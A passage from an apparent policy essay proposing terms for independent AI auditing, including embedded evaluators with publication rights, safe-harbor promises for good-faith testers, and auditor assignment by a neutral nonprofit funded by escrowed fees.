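Evaluators have already proposed some of the terms. More than 100 people and organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked developers to host several evaluators inside their companies. The evaluators would have full control over what they write and could publish their disagreements with one another and with the developer's staff. Developers couldn't own them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.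 Scale AI would not qualify because of its ties to Meta and other developers.

Developers can also protect outside researchers by contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers publish rules for good-faith testing and promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing that follows those rules. Legislators would still have to decide whether to protect auditors from lawsuits by other people. Brundage and colleagues want any such protection to be narrow, so that victims still have someone to sue.

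The companies that signed the White House Accord could test neutral assignment almost immediately, because nothing in the voluntary pledges that Stan describes stops them from letting an independent nonprofit choose their auditors. They could put three years' fees in a fund they can't withdraw from and agree in advance that the auditors may publish a summary. A developer could still refuse to sign again after three years, but it couldn't drop an auditor during an investigation.
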